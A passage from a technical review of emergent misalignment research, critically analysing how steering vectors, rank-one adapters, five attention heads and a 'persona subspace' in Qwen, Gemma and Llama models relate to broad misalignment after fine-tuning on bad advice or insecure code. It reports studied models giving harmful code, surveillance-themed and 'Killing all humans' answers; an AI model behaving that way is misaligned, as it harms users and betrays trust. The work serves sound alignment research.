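The experiment shows that these averaged vectors do not account for the misalignment, but it does not establish the researchers' broader conclusion that no single vector at one layer does. Extracted vectors also did worse than vectors trained from scratch in the Gemma experiments, and an average over unrelated text may be a poor estimate of what the adapter adds when it matters. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, got stronger effects than fine-tuning by adding averaged shifts at several layers, but they used a different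 test, compliance with harmful requests.

### Vectors trained on one example

Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained steering vectors for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct instead of an adapter. Each vector was trained on a single prompt, which asked for a web server and supplied the beginning of the code. Gradient descent adjusted the vector to make a specific harmful continuation more likely, such as a command that deletes every file on the server. The target was a fixed fraction of the log-probability that the unsteered model gave the same code when told to write something harmful. Dunefsky used a set target instead of maximizing the probability to try to keep the vector from merely memorizing the code.

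Dunefsky made four such vectors, each for a different kind of harmful code, and all of them led to misaligned answers to the eight general questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model steered with each of the four vectors used words beginning with "surveil" 2, 27, 18 and 10 times per 100 answers, while the unsteered model never did. The harmful-code vectors often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a second vector that suppresses refusals. On its own, the second vector caused much less misalignment.

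The four vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.22 to 0.37, with a median of 0.27. If all the cosines were 0.27, the squared singular values of the four unit vectors would be 1.81, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.73. Three components would capture 82% of the total, so the effective rank at 95% would be 4. Yet any one of the vectors is enough to induce misalignment when combined with the anti-refusal vector.

Like the vectors trained in Gemma, these vectors could work through a single mechanism despite their low cosines. If each had a cosine of 0.52 with one shared direction, that would account for the median cosine between them. Dunefsky trained one more vector to make the model answer "Killing all humans" to a question about passing the time. Its cosines with the other four were only 0.08 to 0.11, but it could still act through the shared direction if its cosine with that direction were about 0.18. In a quick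 check, the average of the harmful-code vectors also misaligned the model, as one would expect if they lay in a cone like those for refusal.

Comparisons between fine-tuned models also give conflicting results. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found similar misalignment directions in models trained on different data, but *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports nearly orthogonal directions in a related setting.

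Even a single vector could produce different behavior at different strengths. At low strengths, the vector for one kind of attack code made the model talk about topics such as suppressing dissent. At high strengths, the answers turned to code and hacking. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that a weakly applied vector conveys only the part of its meaning that fits the question, while a strongly applied one overrides the question.

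### Why a rank-one update does not make misalignment one-dimensional

When a rank-one adapter is applied to the last matrix of one layer's MLP, its output goes straight into the residual stream. Every change it makes at that point lies along b, and only the amount, a·x, varies from token to token. This follows from the construction, so it is true whatever the adapter was trained to do.

Later layers then respond to the push. For a small push, and leaving aside the influence of other tokens, the change in a later activation is about

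(a·x) J(x)b

Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the later activation responds to small changes at the adapted layer. In a linear network, J would be the same for every input, and all the later changes would lie along Jb. In a transformer, J depends on x because the effects of normalization, attention and the MLPs vary with context, so the vectors J(x)b for 200 prompts could point in 200 independent directions. The later changes differ even more once the model starts generating text, because its output becomes part of its input. An answer about fraud and an answer about dictators add different text to the context, which produces different activations.

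Measurements of ordinary LoRA fine-tunes show how spread out the changes in activations can be. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32B Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice and recorded how the activations shifted on training and evaluation prompts, excluding the answers. They then tried to reconstruct each evaluation shift from the average training shift and the largest principal components of the training shifts.

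At the last token of the prompt, the match between the rebuilt and the true shift improved steadily with more components, reaching a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9 with 128. The shifts on new prompts therefore overlap considerably with those on training prompts, but they do not lie along one line. At a cosine of 0.9, the rebuilt shift still does not capture 19% of the true shift's squared length, and at 0.7 this rises to 51%.

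Zhang and colleagues also found that evaluation prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning shifted more similarly to them during fine-tuning. At layer 32, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained 26%. This supports the idea that fine-tuning affects responses to new questions through representations those questions already share with the training data. The experiment did not use rank-one adapters, so it does not show how much later layers expand a rank-one change.

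The update may also activate a mechanism the model already had. Financial advice contains no opinions about world domination, so the content of those answers must come largely from what the model learned earlier. Drake and Eberstadt could read a misalignment direction from the base model's activations, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projecting out a subspace of this kind during fine-tuning prevents broad misalignment. If the update does activate an existing mechanism, its rank measures how much it takes to trigger the behavior, and the mechanism itself could have any number of dimensions.

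Projecting out b immediately after the adapter deletes everything the adapter added, as well as the original model's own component along b. If the original model stays aligned without that component, removing this one direction eliminates the misalignment. But this works because we know where the change entered. We can't infer from it how many directions we would have to remove a few layers later, or in a model that became misaligned in another way.

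### Five attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, instead looked for the parts of the model that carry the change. They studied three rank-32 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on one of Turner and colleagues' three sets of bad advice. For each fine-tune, they computed the difference in mean activation between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 in the direction of that difference.

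Three of the 368 heads were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, we would expect about 0.001 heads in common. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because the models share the same starting weights and some heads may affect layer 23 strongly after almost any fine-tuning.

Haseeb and Tahir next let each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model on the same text. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. They required a coherence score of at least 70, so their rates are not directly comparable with rates based on a cutoff of 50.

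| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned, no replacement | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The models did not become less coherent, so incoherent output does not explain the drop. The evidence is strong for finance and sports but weaker for medicine. There, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 20.2.

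The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each per condition, and these models misbehave unusually often on those prompts. On a wider set of 168 prompts, the unedited models gave misaligned answers 27–35% of the time. Each fine-tuned model came from a single training run, so we don't know whether the same heads would be found with another random seed.

The three shared heads seem to have similar effects in each model. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. On average, the transplanted outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The fixed answers all came from the medical model, and the test did not measure what a model writes freely.

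The number of heads, here five, is different from the number of directions they affect. Each head in this model can write to as many as 128 dimensions, so five heads could affect up to 640 directions, or they could all push along the same one. Haseeb and Tahir selected the heads for pushing toward a single direction in each model, so the same effect can be correctly described as several components or as one direction. They fixed the number at five when they chose the heads, so it doesn't measure how many heads misalignment needs, and between 11% and 23% of answers were still misaligned after the replacement.

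## A persona subspace measured in activations, in training and in weights

Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes closest to taking all three measurements on one behavior. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a few directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations that separate a reckless writer from a careful one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training prevented emergent misalignment entirely, but keeping them out of the weight changes made no difference.

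### Extracting the subspace

The method compares activations on the same text under two descriptions of its writer. The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. It then processes that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a writer who gives reckless, harmful guidance and once after a prompt describing a writer who gives cautious, helpful guidance. The answer's tokens are identical in both runs, so the difference in their activations comes from the description of the writer. This shows that the model represents the description, but not that the model would act on it.

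Nadaf used 12 questions, each with its own pair of descriptions, in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Averaging over the answer's tokens gives one difference per question at each of 24 layers, for a total of 288 differences per domain. The four largest singular components of these differences span the domain's persona subspace.

The rank of four was chosen before the run, so it is not a measured dimension. The differences are more concentrated than a rank of four suggests. Their stable rank, the total squared size divided by that of the largest component, was between 2.0 and 2.3, so the largest component held 43–50% of the squared size.

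To compare two domains, let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span their subspaces. The overlap is

‖UᵀV‖²/4 = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ₄)/4

where the θᵢ are the angles between the subspaces. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Over the six pairs of domains, the average was 0.513. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of this 5,120-dimensional stream have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

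That is 657 times the chance level, but random subspaces are a very weak baseline. The overlap between domains was 0.801 when Nadaf contrasted writing styles instead of writers, and 0.455 when the prompts differed in topic. Any contrast that comes from similar instructions in each domain will probably give an overlap far above chance.

The persona directions are mostly distinct from the style and topic directions. Nadaf merged the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for each contrast, and the persona core had an overlap of 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core.

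The interventions use separate subspaces for layers 18, 24 and 30, with up to four directions at each layer. The overlap figures are for subspaces that pool 24 layers, so they do not apply directly to these single-layer subspaces.

### What each intervention did

The fine-tuning data were risky financial advice. The test used 83 prompts, and the answers were scored in the usual way. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

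| Intervention | Misaligned | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace ablated throughout training | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace, 27.7% with no ablation |
| Subspace ablated after training | 17.7% | 28.2% with a random subspace, 27.9% with no ablation |
| Leading direction added to the untouched model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random vector |
| Subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |
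| Only the subspace kept in the weight gradient | 11.5% | 26.7% with no filter |

For the first row, Nadaf projected the subspace out at the three layers on every training pass, then switched the projection off before testing. The 0.0% is therefore the misalignment rate of the trained weights without the projection, measured on 2,100 answers from three training runs. With extreme-sports advice as the training data, this ablation lowered misalignment from 25.9% to 0.0%. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.02% with ablation and 25.3% without it.

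For the third row, Nadaf added one direction at each of the three layers and measured its strength as a fraction of the typical activation's length. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. At 0.30, 98% of answers were still coherent, but at 0.50 fewer than 5% were.

One direction per layer was enough to induce misalignment, and removing up to four per layer during training was enough to prevent it. Nadaf did not test smaller sets, so neither number is an established minimum.

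### Is the subspace necessary and sufficient?

Nadaf calls the subspace necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment. The main problem with "necessary" is that the ablation also eliminated the behavior the model was fine-tuned on. The fine-tuned model gave reckless answers to 90.2% of financial test questions without the ablation and 0.0% with it, although Nadaf had required in advance that the rate fall by no more than 5 points. The ablation may therefore have kept the model from learning to give bad financial advice in the first place, which would leave it nothing to generalize to other topics.

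A fine-tune on harmless data kept its trained behavior under the same ablation, but this is weak evidence because the scores for trained behavior and misalignment come from the same alignment rating. An intervention that makes every answer look aligned will therefore score 0% for trained behavior on a harmful task and 100% on a harmless one. Nadaf acknowledges that the ablation may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, but did not run the available test of that ability on this model.

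Drake and Eberstadt separated misalignment from the narrow behavior more cleanly in a model trained on insecure code. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA and projected a single persona direction out of the late layers during training. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction and 4.75% with no ablation. Most of the narrow behavior survived, since the model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the random control. But with 800 answers per condition, the difference in misalignment from the random control is only about 22 answers, and each condition had one training run.

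The control is also weak. As Nadaf notes, the random subspace had the same rank as the persona subspace but held a much smaller share of the activations, so the difference in effect may partly reflect how much each ablation removed. The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with the model's default assistant character, at an average cosine of 0.565. When Nadaf made the subspace orthogonal to that direction and repeated the ablation, misalignment was again 0.0%. The overlap therefore doesn't explain the effect, but the amount removed could still explain part of it.

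The claim that the direction is sufficient to cause misalignment is better supported, in a limited sense. Adding the direction causes misalignment, and adding a random vector of the same length does not. But this does not establish that fine-tuning works by adding the direction. The injected model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one, so the injection did not reproduce the size of the effect. To connect the injection to fine-tuning, one would add the direction by the same amount that fine-tuning moves the activations along it.

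Other directions can also exceed the effect of fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that 20% of its steering experiments on candidate features, across several models, induced misalignment. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of coherent answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. How far fine-tuning had shifted a feature did not predict how well it steered, so a direction can be sufficient for misalignment without being the one through which fine-tuning causes it. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of misalignment.

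The effect was much weaker when Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5-32B checkpoint and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. With the direction added, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Nadaf's results come from one model and one fine-tuning method. Because that model was already instruction-tuned, the results do not show whether pretraining or later training created the subspace.

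Nadaf also argues that fine-tuning uses the persona subspace from the first step, but the calculation offered as evidence doesn't involve that subspace, so it doesn't support the claim. The calculation uses a margin, which is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. The first weight update on insecure code raises this margin slightly more than the first update on the same code presented as teaching material. The cosines between the update and the direction that raises the margin fastest were 0.0194 and 0.0179. Because the code is identical, this difference suggests that the apparent intent matters, although the cosine for harmless chat data was higher than both, at 0.0235.

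### Misalignment that survives ablation

When Nadaf ablated the subspace in a model that was already misaligned, 64% of the misalignment remained (95% interval 48% to 83%).

The 64% of misalignment that remains after removing the subspace may not equal the share of the mechanism that lies outside it. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer whenever the sum of two contributions exceeds 0.5, and the subspace and the rest of the mechanism each contribute 1. Removing the subspace leaves a sum of 1, so all of the misalignment remains even though the subspace supplied half of the original sum. If the threshold were 1.5, the same removal would eliminate the misalignment.

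Nadaf offers two explanations. The model may produce the trained behavior by other routes, or ablation at three layers may be too weak. Results from other models support the second explanation. According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues lowered misalignment from 17% to 4% by ablating a direction at one layer, and to 0.25% by ablating it at every layer. Drake and Eberstadt ablated a persona direction in a Qwen2.5-32B model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating it in the most effective band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left the rate near 21.4%. Ablating the persona direction at all layers lowered misalignment to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent.

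Both explanations can be true. Layers after the last ablated one can write the missing component again, but only if other directions still carry the information needed to do so. Ablating more layers then works by repeatedly deleting the component that layers rebuild from that information.

The subspace may also not fully match the directions that fine-tuning changed. Nadaf took it from the untouched model, while the other two groups took their directions from misaligned models. Directions from misaligned models can depend on the training data. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from insecure code and from medical, financial and sports advice, after rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance. The cosines between directions from different data sets were only 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between directions from different training runs on the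 same code data.

Ablating a misalignment direction derived from a different data set can increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a version of Olmo-3.1-32B that gave misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but ablating a direction from the same base model trained on insecure code raised it.

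Nadaf found much more agreement between three published fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice. Their activation changes had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement with Drake and Eberstadt. In Drake and Eberstadt's data, the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04 after the rescaling. A large shared component can therefore reflect directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway.

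Another result suggests that steering more strongly along one direction does not always remove misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Steering it toward honesty lowered misalignment from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, so at least half of the misalignment remained. Yet the steered model scored 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively, on a separate honesty test, above the original aligned model's 56.3%. Honesty is only one part of alignment, so this does not show how much misalignment would remain after steering along a persona direction.

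Ablating the subspace throughout training forces the model to learn without it, and in Nadaf's runs the model never became misaligned. After training, the weights may already contain several ways to produce the same behavior. A direction can therefore be necessary for learning a behavior but not for producing it afterward.

### Why steering away during training can backfire

The effect of a training-time intervention also depends on whether it projects a direction out or steers away from it. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from a persona direction. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, while random directions of the same length gave 15.5–19.4%.

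Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to compensation. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when the activations have an amount c of the persona direction, and the steering subtracts s. Training then pushes the weights to supply

c + s

so that c remains after the subtraction. Once the steering stops, the weights still supply c + s. The first run fits this account, since misalignment was 24.0% with no steering, 37.8% at a strength of 2 and 51.2% at a strength of 4.

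Projection creates no such pressure. It sets the component to zero no matter how much of it the earlier layers supply, so supplying more cannot lower the loss. Adding the direction during training should have the opposite effect to subtracting it, because the weights need to supply only c − s. Drake and Eberstadt report that Chen and colleagues (2025) added directions during training to keep models from acquiring unwanted traits.

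Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the rise that the persona direction mediates the misalignment caused by ordinary medical fine-tuning. But under the compensation account, if training makes the weights add a direction that can cause misalignment, misalignment will rise whether or not ordinary fine-tuning would have used that direction. The rise is therefore better evidence that the direction can cause misalignment than that ordinary fine-tuning uses it.

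They also found that steering toward the persona while training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than the random control. They take this as evidence that movement along one direction cannot explain emergent misalignment. But the compensation account predicts the same result, because the steering already supplies the persona component, so training adds less of it to the weights. Insecure code also causes little misalignment at this model size, so there was little to detect.

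### Directions that are read and directions that are written

To keep the persona subspace out of the weights, Nadaf trained adapters only on the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. At every step, a filter removed the part of the gradient that would make these matrices write along the subspace:

G′ = (I − UUᵀ)G

Here G is the gradient of the adapter's output matrix B, and U contains the 12 persona directions from the three layers. The filtered model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the filter, and it learned the bad financial advice about as well. The adapters in the activation experiment covered more matrices, so each result should be compared with its own control.

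The results can differ because the layers between a weight change and a later readout transform what the weights add to the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and later layers read the persona from the first, so the readout direction is u = (1, 0). A weight change adds b = (0, 1), which has no component along u. The next layer then adds the second coordinate to the first, turning b into (1, 1), and the persona readout rises by 1.

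Projecting u out of the weight change does nothing here, because b is already perpendicular to u. Projecting u out of the activations after the next layer removes the whole effect on the readout. If J is the matrix that describes how the next layer transforms its input, the effect on the readout is

u·(Jb) = (Jᵀu)·b

The direction that matters in the weights is therefore Jᵀu, which is (1, 1) in this example. Projecting it out of b leaves (−½, ½). The next layer turns this into (0, ½), so the readout no longer changes.

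Evidence from a rank-one adapter is consistent with this. Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.04 between the adapter's output vector and the misalignment direction in the activations. By layer 40, the change in activations had a cosine of 0.42 with the misalignment direction. The adapter's output was still somewhat related to that direction, since removing the direction from the adapter's own output lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%.

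When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the 12-dimensional persona subspace, training still produced 11.5% misalignment, and the model gave the trained bad advice in about half of the relevant answers instead of four-fifths. Confining the updates to these 12 of 5,120 output directions preserved over two-fifths of the misalignment, while excluding them preserved all of it. Updates along different directions therefore seem to lead to similar behavior. But Nadaf did not try confining the updates to 12 random directions, so we do not know how much of the 11.5% depends on the choice of subspace.

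Drake and Eberstadt found a similar mismatch between activations and weights. In their rank-one fine-tune on insecure code, the average change in activation had a cosine of only 0.17 with the persona direction, so that direction accounted for about 3% of the change's squared length. In the 32B model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating one direction from the activations had removed more than half of the misalignment. But when they kept only the largest components of that model's weight change, misalignment rose steadily as they kept more, and approached the full rate within the 256 they tested. This result describes that one update, not the smallest rank that could produce the misalignment.

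### Editing the weights after training

Nadaf also tried to remove misalignment from the fine-tuned weights by subtracting the part of the weight change that wrote along the persona directions. This part made up 0.3% of the update's squared size. A random 12-dimensional subspace would contain 12/5,120, or 0.23%, on average, so the update was barely more concentrated in the persona directions than in random ones.

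Subtracting the component therefore changed little. The three published fine-tunes had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 nats, and the subtraction lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15 nats. In two of the three models, the margin for the bad advice the model was trained on fell more than the general margin. Removing a random component of equal size also changed the general margin in two models, so some of these small changes are not specific to the persona.

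Nadaf also tested whether an edit removes a structure or only hides it. The edit projected the 12 persona directions out of the outputs of six matrices in the untouched model, two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Repeating the extraction on the edited model gave almost the same directions, with cosines to the originals close to 0.99. About 97% of the re-extracted structure lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

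The edit changed only 6 of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream. The other 90 and the original token embeddings could still write along the cleared directions. Nadaf describes the structure as having re-formed, but it did not need to, because these weights were unchanged and the model had no further training. Nadaf accepts that the 97% describes what can be read from the activations, not a change in the weights.

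The edited model also responded as easily as before when Nadaf added the persona direction to its activations. In both models, 0.15 was the lowest strength that raised the margin by at least 4 nats. Above that, the margin rose about 21% faster with strength in the edited model. This is a weak test of whether the edit worked, because adding a vector directly to the residual stream bypasses the edited matrices. It does show that later layers still respond to the direction, which an edit of this kind does not prevent.

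### A separate write core

The three published fine-tunes share some output directions, though these are not the persona directions. Nadaf took the four largest output components of each model's weight change in the middle half of the layers and combined them into an eight-dimensional "write core". In a new fine-tune without restrictions, 17.1% of the squared size of the adapters' output matrices lay in this core, about a hundred times the chance level of 0.16% (8/5,120).

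This does not show that the core is specific to misalignment. All three fine-tunes taught bad advice in a similar format, so the core could include directions for giving advice of any kind. Building a comparable core from harmless fine-tunes would help to distinguish misalignment from advice-giving, but Nadaf did not do this.

Keeping a fine-tune out of the write core lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for keeping it out of a random subspace of equal rank. The difference from unrestricted training was statistically significant when Nadaf treated all 195 test items as independent (p = 0.033), but not when Nadaf grouped items with the same prompt (p = 0.052). The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and there is no corresponding figure for the random subspace. Writing to the write core therefore matters more than writing to the persona directions,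 but training can produce nearly as much misalignment without writing there.

As a side effect, the restriction weakened the model's preference for writing text such as a villain's dialogue or an explanation of malware instead of refusing. A second margin, which measures this preference, fell from 9.31 to 3.50 nats, while the random restriction left it at 9.56. Both margins rise when the model is more likely to write text by a bad character, so the small fall in misalignment could be part of a general drop in its tendency to write such text.

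Nadaf regards the persona subspace and the write core as two sides of one structure, but did not measure how they are related. Computing Jᵀu for the persona directions would test this directly, since it gives the weight directions to which the persona readout responds. This takes one backward pass per prompt. If those weight directions lay largely inside the write core, the persona subspace and the write core would be connected as Nadaf suggests. The Jᵀu directions would also be a better target for weight edits than the persona directions themselves. Edits along the persona directions failed, but that is little evidence about edits elsewhere in the weights.
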